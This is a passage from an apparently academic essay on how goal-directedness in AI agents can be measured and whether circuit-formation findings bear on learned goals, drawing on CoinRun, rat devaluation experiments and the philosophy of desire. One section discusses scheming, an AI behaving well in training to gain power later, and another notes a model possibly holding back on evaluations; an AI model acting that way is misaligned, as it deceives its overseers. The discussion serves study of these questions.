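The score depends heavily on which outcomes the utility function covers. For example, a mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time. Assuming that it wants the cheese doesn't help predict what it does, so its score is zero. But if the utility function rewards going left, the same mouse scores 0.69. As MacDermott and colleagues note, any fully predictable system gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions. On the CoinRun agent's training levels, the score would barely distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching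 the end of the level.

A high score is also different from a strong desire. The team tested their measure on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal area and avoid a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, the score for the agent's actual goal fell, even though the agent still behaved optimally. More ways of moving now led to the goal area, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. When they instead used the method to find a utility function, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal area. A goal the agent did not have therefore fitted its behavior better than its actual goal.

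### Separating the goal from the ability

A mouse that misses the cheese a fifth of the time might have a poor nose, or it might not care very much. An observer who records only where the cheese was and where the mouse went will give it 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticize earlier measures for mixing up these cases. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal, and compute it as

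(R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the average reward the system earns, R₀ is what random actions would earn, and R_c is the most that a system with its capabilities could earn. Give the mouse a reward of 1 for cheese and 0 otherwise. If its nose misleads it a fifth of the time, then R_c is 0.8 and it scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If its nose is perfect, R_c is 1 and it scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

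R_c is hard to find. The team gave language models tasks with toy blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower from two of them. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had random errors, so a good estimate required several. The team first tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when that was its whole task. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it estimated as carefully during the larger task, and compared this with the tower it actually built.

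Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. The models dated from early 2025 or before, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The difference between what models can do and what they actually do is the more lasting finding. On a task that combined planning with building, no model performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to the best they could do. GPT-4o built almost perfectly when told what to build, but did no better than the others when it also had to plan.

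The method still relies on behavior to infer capability, so a model that held back equally on the small task and the large one would look fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues also measure only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing a learned goal of its own. A researcher who wants to know which goals training produced should care more about that possibility than about the score.

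### Every behavior fits some goal

The measures so far start from a list of candidate goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, instead let the observer consider any goals and beliefs, and ask which are consistent with a system's behavior. They assume the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer then imagines an environment, which need not resemble the real one, and a success signal that can occur in it. The ascription is permissible if no other behavior would give a higher chance of at least one success in that environment.

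Every system has a permissible ascription, though it may be trivial. If success is equally likely whatever the system does, any behavior is optimal. McGregor and colleagues prove that a goal can make a system's behavior the only optimal one if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same history. A deterministic system has such a goal in an environment where any departure from its behavior makes success impossible. If a system chooses at random, its behavior is a mixture of deterministic behaviors. When the mixture is optimal, so is each behavior in it, so the mixture can't be the only optimal one. The mouse that turns toward the cheese 80 percent of the time is therefore not an ideal cheese-seeker, because any goal that makes its behavior optimal must make turning to either side equally good.

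These results imply that behavior can rule out very little. The mathematics allows an environment that punishes every departure from what the system does, even though this resembles the bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), doubts that behavior can distinguish agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively.

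Dennett's partial answer is that an ascription reveals a pattern only if it is shorter than the data it describes. Describing an environment that punishes every departure from a behavior requires writing out the whole behavior, so it fails this test. "It wants to win at Go" passes because it is much shorter than a list of moves. The test favors some ascriptions over others, but it needs a measure of length, and observers with different languages or background knowledge may measure length differently. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank ascriptions. They suspect that limits on memory and computation will help, since these change which behaviors are optimal. For example, a driver who has to take the second exit, but can't remember whether he has passed the first, does best to choose at random at each exit.

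Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, include a system's internal states in the test for whether it has a goal. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of its situation and tries to collect reward. Biehl and Virgo assume that the observer knows the system's internal states and how they change, and they look for a way to interpret each state as beliefs about a hidden world. For this interpretation to hold, each input must move the system to a state whose beliefs follow from Bayes' rule, and the system's actions must be the best ones given those beliefs and the reward.

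Suppose a mouse sniffs several times and keeps a count of left-pointing sniffs minus right-pointing ones. If each sniff points toward the cheese two thirds of the time, a count of k can stand for odds of 2^k to 1 that the cheese is on the left. Another left-pointing sniff adds one to the count and should double the odds, so this interpretation is consistent. If the count can't go above 3, the interpretation fails there, because another left-pointing sniff should still double the odds but doesn't change the count.

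This is a stricter test than good prediction, but it still doesn't locate a goal inside the system. The beliefs must correspond to internal states, but the reward is part of the observer's interpretation and need not exist anywhere in the machine. The beliefs must also be consistent, but they can be false. Even under a perfectly consistent interpretation, a mouse could be wrong about where cheese comes from. Definitions that identify a goal by its causal role require more.

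### What the same behavior can hide

McGregor and colleagues assume complete knowledge of a system's behavior, which nobody has for a trained network. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study the more realistic case where an observer has seen the system in some conditions and wants to predict its behavior in others. They still make the observer's task easier by assuming that the system acts on a model of the world, always picks what it expects to be best, and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. At first they also assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximize.

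Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for patients of five equally common types. In training, two of the types have a certain blood pressure, and the other three never do. Doctors then want to use the AI on patients who take a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure. In the training data, treatment 1 works for both of the types who had that blood pressure, and treatment 0 works for only one of them. That gives treatment 1 a lead of one type in five, or 0.2. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond under the second drug, so they could shift the lead by up to 0.6 in either direction. The AI might therefore expect treatment 1 to do better than treatment 0 by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4.

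Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that fit the training data exactly. In one, treatment 1 helps 80 percent of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 helps 20 percent. In the other, treatment 1 helps 40 percent and treatment 0 helps 80 percent. Two AIs with the same goal but different models would have behaved identically in training, yet would choose different treatments for patients on the second drug.

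The observer's uncertainty shrinks if the new condition was common in training, and it shrinks further if the observer has seen the system under several different interventions. But if the system learns that its environment has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much training data there is. The observer also can't rule out any decision if the system is maximizing something other than what the observer thinks and the observer knows nothing about how the two things are related. If the two usually go together, the observer can again set limits on the system's preferences, but the limits are wider.

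Different combinations of goals and beliefs can therefore explain the same behavior. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may dislike cheese, or it may think the cheese is on the other side. McGregor and colleagues note that, in general, an observer can infer an agent's preferences from its choices only if the observer knows its beliefs, and vice versa. Someone could therefore maintain that the CoinRun agent wants the coin but can't recognize it away from the wall. Further tests can make this explanation less plausible, for instance by showing that the agent reacts to coins in other places, but interpreting each result still requires some assumption about what the agent believes.

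One response is to examine the model's internals as well as its behavior. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compared a language model's moves on a grid with the best possible ones and then trained probes on its activations. The probes recovered a rough map, including the approximate positions of the model and its destination, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. This is evidence about what the model believes, which an observer of behavior alone lacks. But representing where the destination is differs from having a criterion for choosing to go there.

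MacDermott's score may also fail to reveal differences in how goals form in the robot with the table and the robot with the planner. A researcher could compute the score at every training checkpoint and might well see a plateau followed by a sudden rise. If the two robots' choices improved in step, their curves would be identical, even if the mechanisms behind them formed differently. Either row of the table improves the robot's choices by itself. The planner has a part that predicts outcomes and a part that compares them, and each may be useless until the other works.

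## The argument that circuit results do not apply to goals

A skeptic could accept every result about induction heads and still deny that any of it bears on goals. The argument has three premises.

1. Joint-formation results concern parts that researchers identify by mechanism, such as a head that attends to the previous token.
2. People identify goals by patterns of behavior.
3. These two ways of identifying things do not line up, so a goal need not correspond to any part, or set of parts, that a circuit study would find.

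The conclusion is that if the parts of a circuit form together, nothing follows about how a goal forms.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which people defend on three different grounds. First, a trained system may have no inner goal, only behavior that observers find convenient to describe with one. In that case, there is no history of the goal's formation to study. Second, one goal may have many mechanisms, so finding one of them in one network reveals little about the goal elsewhere. The goal may then have a history in each network, but a different one each time. Third, the content of a goal may be indeterminate, so researchers could fully describe the mechanism and trace its whole history without learning which goal it serves.

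The skeptic's conclusion is also too strong. Suppose the CoinRun agent stopped moving right whenever researchers removed a certain circuit. The time when that circuit formed would then help explain when the agent began to move right, and so when an observer could first ascribe a goal to it. This still wouldn't show that the goal has parts, or that those parts depended on one another. The skeptic should therefore claim only that the fact that a circuit's parts formed together is not, by itself, evidence that a goal's parts did.

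Premise 2 could mean either that behavior is our evidence for goals or that goals consist in behavior. A doctor can diagnose measles from a rash, but measles is a viral infection, not a rash. Similarly, a goal might be something inside the system even if we know of it only through behavior. If premise 2 is only about evidence, it doesn't support premise 3, and the skeptic has to argue for premise 3 separately. This reply doesn't refute any of the three grounds. Two of them have medical parallels, since a rash may have no infection behind it and different infections can cause similar rashes. The other, indeterminate content, has no medical parallel because a virus isn't about anything.

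### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against inner goals. They are responding to the worry that an AI might behave well in training only as a strategy for gaining power later, which AI safety researchers call scheming. One argument for this worry, taken from Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), is that many goals would lead an AI to scheme and only a few would lead it to behave well without scheming, so training should, other things equal, produce a schemer.

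Belrose and Pope object that this treats training as if it first picked a goal at random and then built the behavior around it. They call the underlying assumption "goal realism", the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental. They instead hold "goal reductionism", the view that "goal-talk is just a way of categorizing certain patterns of behavior". On this view, an AI learns many rules of thumb that become active in different contexts, and people may or may not find it useful to sum these up as a goal. They count Dennett as an ally, although he thinks the patterns are real. They also argue that a separate goal component would take a lot of resources for a network to learn.

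One commenter objected that a reductionist could just as well reduce goals to something inside the network. Belrose and Pope had anticipated this in a footnote, where they argue that goals supervene on behavior, meaning that an agent's goal can't change unless its behavior would change in some possible situation. They add that even if two systems could have different goals and behave alike in every situation, the difference would have no practical consequences.

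It can have consequences for anyone who studies training. Take two copies of the two-number model, which outputs xy and should output 1. One has x = 0.1 and y = 1, and the other has x = y ≈ 0.316. Both output 0.1, so they behave identically. But under gradient descent the product grows at the rate

(x² + y²)(1 − xy),

and this is about five times as high in the first copy as in the second. After a little more training, their outputs differ. Belrose and Pope could count further training among the possible situations. But then "behavior" would include how a mechanism responds to updates, and reducing goals to behavior would no longer let anyone ignore the mechanism.

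The example is also relevant to another defense of their view, that learning algorithms act directly on behavior by making some actions more probable and others less. But the algorithms do this by changing weights, and the way the weights are arranged affects which other actions become more probable too. This removes a general reason for thinking that goals must be patterns of behavior. It doesn't show that inner goals exist, and any particular network may still lack one.

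Other defenses of goal realism appeal to prediction. A commenter pointed out that no minimum number of atoms has to split before something counts as a nuclear explosion, yet talk of explosions describes the world well. They also imagined a chess program that has never promoted a pawn to a knight, which is occasionally the best move. The program's past habits give no reason to expect that move, but we would expect it in the right position if we assumed the program was trying to win. This is a good defense of goals as real patterns, but it doesn't show that the program has an inner goal. A pattern can be real without any part of the program corresponding to it, as with the tendency of Dennett's chess program to bring its queen out early.

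Goal reductionism has its own difficulty with prediction. Belrose and Pope say that it makes an AI's goals easy to predict, because one can look at which goals the behavior in the training data illustrates. In CoinRun, the goals of getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end fit the successful runs equally well. Belrose and Pope admit that their view leaves open which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations, which is what people wanted to know about the CoinRun agent.

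### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective might not matter much even if a system had one. They imagine a program that plans operations for a hospital. It generates N plans with a language model, scores each one with a classifier trained to estimate the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This program has an inner objective as Hubinger and colleagues define it, because it searches through options and scores them by an explicit criterion. But "minimize the risk of a lawsuit" may be a poor description of its behavior.

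What the program does depends on the language model and on N as well as on the classifier. Suppose that one proposed plan in 10,000 is to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, and that the classifier gives this plan the best possible score. The chance that at least one such plan is among the N proposals is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N.

The program picks a plan of this kind about 0.1 percent of the time with ten proposals, 63 percent of the time with 10,000, and almost always with 100,000. Increasing the number of proposals therefore changes the program from planning operations to preventing them, even though its criterion stays the same.

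Belrose and Pope conclude that the inner objective acts more like a Bayesian update on the plans the language model tends to propose than like the system's true goal. They also doubt that a larger N would lead to plans such as blackmailing the hospital's administrator. A classifier trained on past medical plans responds to simple features that separated safe plans from risky ones, and mentioning extra checks and cleaning can strengthen those features more than mentioning blackmail.

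They concede that a real inner optimizer is very unlikely to consist of one round of random proposals, but they expect its core dynamics to be similar. That is a conjecture, and the example doesn't support their claim that inner goals would be irrelevant, because the classifier has more influence over the plan as N grows. The program does choose plans by a criterion, but "avoids lawsuits" mislabels it. The criterion is "gets a low score from this classifier", which resembles "avoids lawsuits" only for plans like those the classifier was trained on. So the hospital planner does little to show that a system may have no inner goal. It is better evidence that the content of an inner goal can be hard to state, and that predicting what the goal will lead to also requires knowing the rest of the system.

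### Goals without a separate part

Some writers discuss goals without taking a position on the mechanism. Carlsmith assumes that people will be able to predict the behavior of certain advanced AIs well by treating them as pursuing goals. He calls it a "very open question" whether their internal structure will reflect the distinction between a goal and the machinery used to pursue it. In what he calls clean goal-directedness, the two are separate, so training could change the goal and the same machinery would smoothly serve the new one. In messy goal-directedness, the behavior emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is much harder to tell which of them are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

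Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can reason through new tasks, but they also grab a cookie as they pass the jar without deciding to. His example of the messy kind is two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants to give his wages to animal charities, and Fred loves doing the work efficiently. They are equally fit and intelligent, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion interferes with his work even when he tries his best. Bob's compassion is therefore part of both his values and his abilities.

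If an AI were like Bob, training might have to change many heuristics and patterns of attention together to change its goal, rather than make a small adjustment in one place. This makes premise 3 harder to assess. As the skeptic says, no separate part would be the goal, but mechanisms would still produce the behavior, and researchers could ask how they formed.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a finding in mice that fits this middle position. According to a 2024 study, cells in a mouse's brain track its progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it. That may be so, but a progress signal is also an internal mechanism, and researchers could investigate when one forms in an artificial network. Carlsmith's agnosticism therefore leaves open whether a system has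 an inner goal, and researchers have to settle that question for each system.

### One goal, many mechanisms

Even if every goal-directed system had an inner mechanism, the mechanisms might have little in common. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that two systems may both be directed toward cheese but reach it in radically different ways, and that a single system may contain several algorithms for reaching it. They consider this a serious problem for any probe that looks only at internal states.

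Rajcic and Søgaard support their argument with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 linear feed-forward networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a second classifier could tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Each task was to separate two clouds of artificial data points, whose means and variances differed between the tasks. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, both linear and nonlinear classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that goals "are not directly encoded" in the weights, although they allow that the result may be due to the kind of classifier they used.

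If the two groups of networks behave differently, their weights must contain the information, because the weights determine the behavior. Running a network on a few points from each task would show which points it sorts correctly. If the two groups behaved the same because one dividing line worked for both tasks, studying behavior wouldn't have told them apart either. So the experiment shows at most that these classifiers could not extract the information from this many examples.

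One good reason to think circuit results might not apply to goals is that networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by x and then by y, and that one task requires xy = 1 and another requires xy = −1. Depending on its random starting weights, a network trained on the first task might end at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and one trained on the second at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The product of the two weights identifies the task, but a linear classifier on the weights cannot, because no straight line separates the first pair of points from the second.

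Larger networks have many more arrangements of this kind. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists them for common architectures. In a linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, one can insert any invertible matrix g between the layers:

W₂W₁ = (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁).

The weights on the right differ, but they give the same output for every input. In nonlinear networks, one can usually still reorder the hidden units without changing the outputs. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, far more than 1,000 example networks could cover. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) describes this reordering as a key challenge for reading properties off weights.

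This explanation applies only if the networks had a hidden layer, which Rajcic and Søgaard don't specify. Without one, the weights of a trained network should roughly follow the direction that separates its two clouds, so a linear classifier should have told the tasks apart unless those directions were nearly the same. A chance-level result would then be puzzling, and a reason to check the setup before drawing conclusions about goals.

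Similar experiments have succeeded. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 networks in different ways and identified features of the training setup from short stretches of consecutive weights. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, used thousands of small networks, each trained to mimic one of five simple machines. He gave each network's 4,364 weights, as a single list, to ordinary classifiers, which identified the right machine 87 to 100 percent of the time. In a harder test with 100 randomly generated machines, where guessing would give 1 percent, a decision tree got 3 percent and a small neural network got 46 percent. Since these two nonlinear classifiers did so differently, the failure of one linear and one nonlinear classifier is weak evidence that the weights contain nothing to find.

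Reading weights is easier when the networks have a common starting point. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, found that a linear classifier on a single layer is often enough for models fine-tuned from the same ancestor, while working across unrelated models takes complex architectures. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, predicted which classes of images had been in a model's training data. Subtracting the ancestor's weights before probing raised accuracy from 91 to 97 percent for one family of image models but made almost no difference for another. This fits with Singh's team having trouble transplanting trained weights between networks with different starting points.

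None of these studies found a goal. Identifying the data or task a network was trained on is different from identifying what it pursues, and that distinction also applies to Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment. Their networks sorted points into two groups, without acting in an environment or choosing among options by their consequences. If any task a network performs counts as its goal, the experiment is about goals, but so are Clemens's results, which support the opposite conclusion.

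The argument from multiple realizability doesn't depend on this experiment. The mouse-like robots with the table and the planner show that two mechanisms can produce the same pattern of behavior, and induction heads also differ from network to network. One could reply that a researcher only needs to find the mechanism for a goal in the network under study. Singh's team found how the parts of one circuit depended on one another without assuming that every network solves the task the same way. The reply works for a single network, unless that network uses several mechanisms at once to pursue the goal. Multiple realizability is still an objection to applying a result from one network to another.

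### A classifier for goal-directedness

Rajcic and Søgaard's main example of a mechanistic approach is *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024). Xu and Rivera call a policy goal-directed to the extent that it looks more like a near-optimal policy for a randomly chosen reward function than like a policy chosen at random. They train a classifier on examples of both kinds. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of being the first kind, the policy's score is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. In a second version, they compare policies for sparse rewards, which depend on only a few states, with policies for rewards spread over all states. They expect sparse rewards to require an agent to look further ahead.

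They then tried something analogous on a language model, Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned some copies on math problems with a loss that covered every token, and others with a loss that covered only one random token per sequence. They trained a classifier on the models' activations to tell the two kinds apart. On models fine-tuned on a different set of math problems, it ranked one-token training as the sparsest, followed by ten-token training and then full training. Xu and Rivera report more than 70 percent accuracy for the loss that covered every token.

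This is above chance, perhaps in part because all the models were versions of the same one, which makes their activations easier to compare. But the classifier detected how sparse the training loss had been, and it wasn't built to identify a particular goal. Rajcic and Søgaard criticize inferring goal-directedness from sparsity, and add that such a method still has to distinguish one goal from a slightly more specific one. Xu and Rivera describe their definition as agnostic about internal structure, and they warn that the classifier may be detecting features of the fine-tuning process.

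Their classifiers did badly on another test, which used a simple taxi-driving game. They randomly changed 70 to 80 of the trained policies' actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the classifiers rated these policies about as goal-directed as the originals. So the work doesn't show that different networks share a mechanism for having goals, and it doesn't refute multiple realizability. Its weaknesses also don't show that no such mechanism exists.

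### Flies, black dots and cheese

Researchers who have found the mechanism that guides a system may still be unable to say what its goal is. Belrose and Pope discuss an example from Fodor, who asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. Where most small black dots in the air are flies, a frog that aims at black dots catches just as many flies as one that aims at flies. Fodor thought that natural selection therefore couldn't favor one kind of frog over the other, and he saw this as a problem for the theory. Belrose and Pope think the mistake was to suppose that the frog has an inner goal with a precise content. In their view, evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter.

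Rajcic and Søgaard ask the same kind of question about the mouse. It might want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese or an end to its hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. For any goal described by a list of conditions, one can add another condition and ask whether the longer list was the goal all along.

We can settle some of these questions by creating new situations, such as swapping the cheese for another piece or releasing black dots that aren't flies. A frog that snaps at the dots might be aiming at dots or mistaking them for flies, but we would at least know what it does. Other questions can't be tested this way. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of an astronaut who thinks she is flying to the Evening Star until an astronomer corrects her and says she is flying to Venus. Both names refer to the same planet, so no journey could distinguish the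 two destinations.

They also describe a mouse that has learned to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Whether its goal is cheese then depends partly on what the yellow things around it are. Belrose and Pope similarly write that a change in external circumstances might change a goal without any change in the brain. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that goals supervene on behavior, because if nothing inside the mouse has changed, it will respond to every input as before. The two claims are consistent only if "behavior" includes what the mouse eats, not just how it moves when it sees yellow. But then a goal depends on more than the system itself, and neither the system's circuits nor its responses to inputs would be enough to identify the goal.

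A commenter replied that the difference often doesn't matter, because an AI that filled the solar system with flies that are also black dots would be equally alarming whether it wanted flies or black dots. This is right as long as both goals lead to the same actions. In CoinRun, the two goals led to different actions once somebody moved the coin.

This reply therefore does not solve the problem of indeterminate content, which arises even for people who define goals as inner objectives, as the hospital planner shows. But the problem supports the skeptic less than the other grounds would. In a simulated frog, one part might detect small dark moving shapes and another fire the tongue. If researchers showed by clamping that these parts had formed together, their result would stand whether we say that the frog wants flies or black dots. They could also predict from the detector that the frog will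 snap at a black dot that isn't a fly.

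## Goals defined by their causal role

The skeptic contrasts the mechanisms that circuit studies describe with the patterns of behavior that people use to identify goals. Functionalism, a family of views in the philosophy of mind, instead defines a mental state, such as a goal, by its causal role, meaning the causes and effects that connect it to inputs, behavior and other mental states. Whatever plays that role in a particular system is the role's realizer, and only research on the system can identify the realizer.

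David Lewis, in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), explains the idea with a murder mystery. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard of X, Y and Z, but the story gives the names meaning because each stands for whoever fills that role in the story. If the guests then learn that the story is true only of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, it follows that X is Plum.

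Lewis treats "belief" and "desire" in the same way. Here the story is what everybody knows about how mental states lead to one another and to behavior, and brain research can discover what the story is true of:

1. By definition, this desire is whatever occupies a certain causal role.
2. According to research, a certain brain state occupies that role.
3. So this desire is that brain state.

The definition leaves open what the occupant consists of. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis allows for currents on a silicon chip or an enormous assemblage of beer cans. But there must be an occupant. If nobody did anything like what the detective described, "X" names no one. In the same way, Lewis holds that ascriptions of beliefs and desires are false if nothing occupies their roles. Small errors in the description don't matter, so a detective who puts Y in the attic at 11:17 instead of 11:37 has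 still identified Y. For Dennett, a good enough pattern in behavior is sufficient for a goal, while Lewis also requires something that produces the pattern in roughly the right way.

### What a desire does

According to the *Desire* article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2009), the most widely held theory defines desire by its connection with action. In the simplest version, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Critics reply that a woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter but doesn't want to. In a more careful version, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. In *Desire*, Pettit (1998) describes an account of this kind as characterizing desire by its role alongside belief rather than by a feeling. Such an account can therefore be applied to a system even if nobody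 knows what, if anything, it feels.

The two versions have different implications for the CoinRun agent. In the simple version, the agent wants to move right because it is disposed to, just as the woman would want to stutter. The careful version distinguishes the goal of getting to the right from a habit of moving right by also requiring the agent to be disposed to go left, or to wait, whenever it believes that is the way to get further right.

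Even the careful version is too broad. In Dennis Stampe's counterexample, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, becomes nervous, and serves that way. Her belief caused the action, but she didn't want the result. Similarly, if a language model writes that its code will probably fail and then writes code that fails, this doesn't show that it wanted the failure. For the result to be a goal, the belief must lead to the action by counting in favor of it.

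Some philosophers answer Stampe by defining a desire as a state whose function is to produce a result, whether or not the state disposes anyone to produce that result. If training gives the parts of a network their functions, as natural selection gives hearts theirs, the CoinRun agent might want the coin. Training strengthened its tendency to move right because moving right led to the coin. When the coin is placed elsewhere, the agent would be failing to get what it wants rather than succeeding at something else. But this definition makes it hard to say that a learned goal differs from the training objective.

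In Timothy Schroeder's theory, to desire an outcome is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The CoinRun agent fits this definition badly. During training, the game program, not the network, checked whether the character had touched the coin. The network also stopped learning after training, so under this definition it would want nothing while it plays. If the desire is anywhere, it seems to be in the training setup. The rest of this discussion concerns what a trained system will do, so it uses the careful action-based definition.

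### Devaluation and changed consequences

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, notes that belief and desire help explain an animal's behavior only in combination. Heyes and Dickinson (1990), in *The Intentionality of Animal Action*, turned this combination into two criteria for goal-directed action. The animal's action must depend on a belief about what the action brings about and on a desire for that result.

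To test for the desire, experimenters make the result less attractive. In a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson, rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind free. With the lever out of reach, the experimenters then gave each rat one of the two kinds, followed by an injection that caused nausea, until the rat refused those pellets. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it produced no food. Rats that had come to dislike the pellets they had worked for pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free ones.

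The experimenters withheld food in the final stage. Otherwise, a rat might have pressed the lever, received a pellet it now found disgusting, and pressed less afterward only because it was unlearning a habit. Both groups had been ill, so comparing them rules out the possibility that illness just made the rats less active.

A habit built up by past reward links the sight of the lever to pressing. It contains no information about which pellet follows, so nothing that happens to the pellet elsewhere can change the habit. Shea (2008) therefore describes immediate sensitivity to devaluation as the signature of a goal-directed system. A habit system adjusts only after considerable experience of missing out on reward. The rats that pressed less had learned on one occasion what the lever produces and on another how bad that food is, so something in them must have stored both facts and combined them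 at the lever. This doesn't show that they compared plans, because the lever may simply have reminded them of the pellet, and the thought of it put them off.

Practice can remove this sensitivity. Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded lever presses stopped pressing once the food was devalued, but rats trained with 500 kept pressing. Later experiments have not always found this effect. An observer who saw only the training would have seen both groups press a lever for food.

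Experimenters test for the belief by changing what the action does. In a 1986 experiment, Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that retreated twice as fast as they ran toward it and came closer when they walked away. The chicks kept chasing it. Their approach did not depend on what it achieved, although it looked purposeful. An animal in this position sometimes gives up, backs off and gets food, and the food then revives its tendency to approach. If it were acting on a belief about the effects of its movements, getting food by backing off should make it do so again.

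The two tests can give four combinations of results.

| Responds at once when the outcome loses value | Responds when the action has new effects | What this suggests about the inside |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | A habit that the situation triggers |
| Yes | No | The value of the outcome matters, but the response to it is fixed |
| No | Yes | Knowledge of what actions do, serving a goal that experience can't easily change |
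| Yes | Yes | Knowledge of what actions do, combined with a value that can change |

The third row shows why a system that fails a devaluation test may still have a goal. A chess program will look for new ways to win after any rule change, but no bad experience will make it stop trying to win. The second row shows why an animal that passes the test may not understand what its actions do. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object to inferring causal knowledge from responses that change with the animal's motivation, because the inference assumes something that needs its own experiment.

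Changing a system's surroundings to see whether its behavior adapts is a weak test of whether a goal causes that behavior. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes a rat that has learned to take three steps to a lever and push it. If the rat starts six steps away, it will probably walk six steps, which the paper takes as a reason to model it as an agent with a goal. A cactus, by contrast, still grows spines in a greenhouse, where no animal will eat it. But the rat would also walk six steps if it followed the rule "walk until you reach the lever, then push", which doesn't mention a goal such as food.

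In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton and colleagues proposed a criterion for agency that applies to any kind of system. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock in a pipe may happen to be the best size for reducing the flow of water, but it isn't an agent, because it would not have grown if the pipe had been wider. They express the criterion with causal graphs, in which some variables represent what happens on an occasion and others represent the rules that govern it. Roughly, a system is an agent if changing the rule for what its actions lead to would change the rule by which it acts. This is closer to the belief test than to devaluation, but it doesn't assume that the system has beliefs.

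### Testing the CoinRun agent

If somebody had swapped the left and right controls before training the CoinRun agent, gradient descent would have produced an agent that pressed the other button, so the agent would have adapted. If somebody swapped them after training, when the weights no longer change, the agent would presumably keep pressing the button that used to move it right and get stuck at the left edge of the level. So whether the agent meets the criterion depends on whether we apply it to the network together with its training or to the finished network alone.

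The favorable verdict means little for learned goals, because training with different controls would also have changed a network that only had a habit of moving right. The unfavorable verdict may be too harsh, because checking what its buttons do was never useful to the network in training. A person trying to get somewhere would also fall over if their legs suddenly moved in reverse. A level where the agent has to go left to get further right is a fairer test, because it changes the consequences of moving right in a way the agent can see.

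A devaluation test would need more preparation. A researcher could train an agent to run right for the coin and also give it a free gem at the start of each level. The researcher would then put the agent in small rooms with no space to run, penalize it for touching one of the two objects, and return it to the levels with its weights fixed. If the agent runs for the sake of the coin, it should run less after a penalty for coins than after a penalty for gems. The gem serves as a control because the network uses the same weights in the rooms and the levels, so any further training might disturb its running.

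The original agent ran past displaced coins, which suggests that it would keep running whichever object had become bad. Penalizing it for touching the end wall would be a more informative test. But if the agent still kept running, it might have only a habit, or it might have a fixed goal that a few bad experiences don't change.

Under this definition, a desire has to contribute to action. The agent doesn't use the critic's estimates when it moves, so they don't fill the role of a desire while it plays.

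### Must a separate part play the role?

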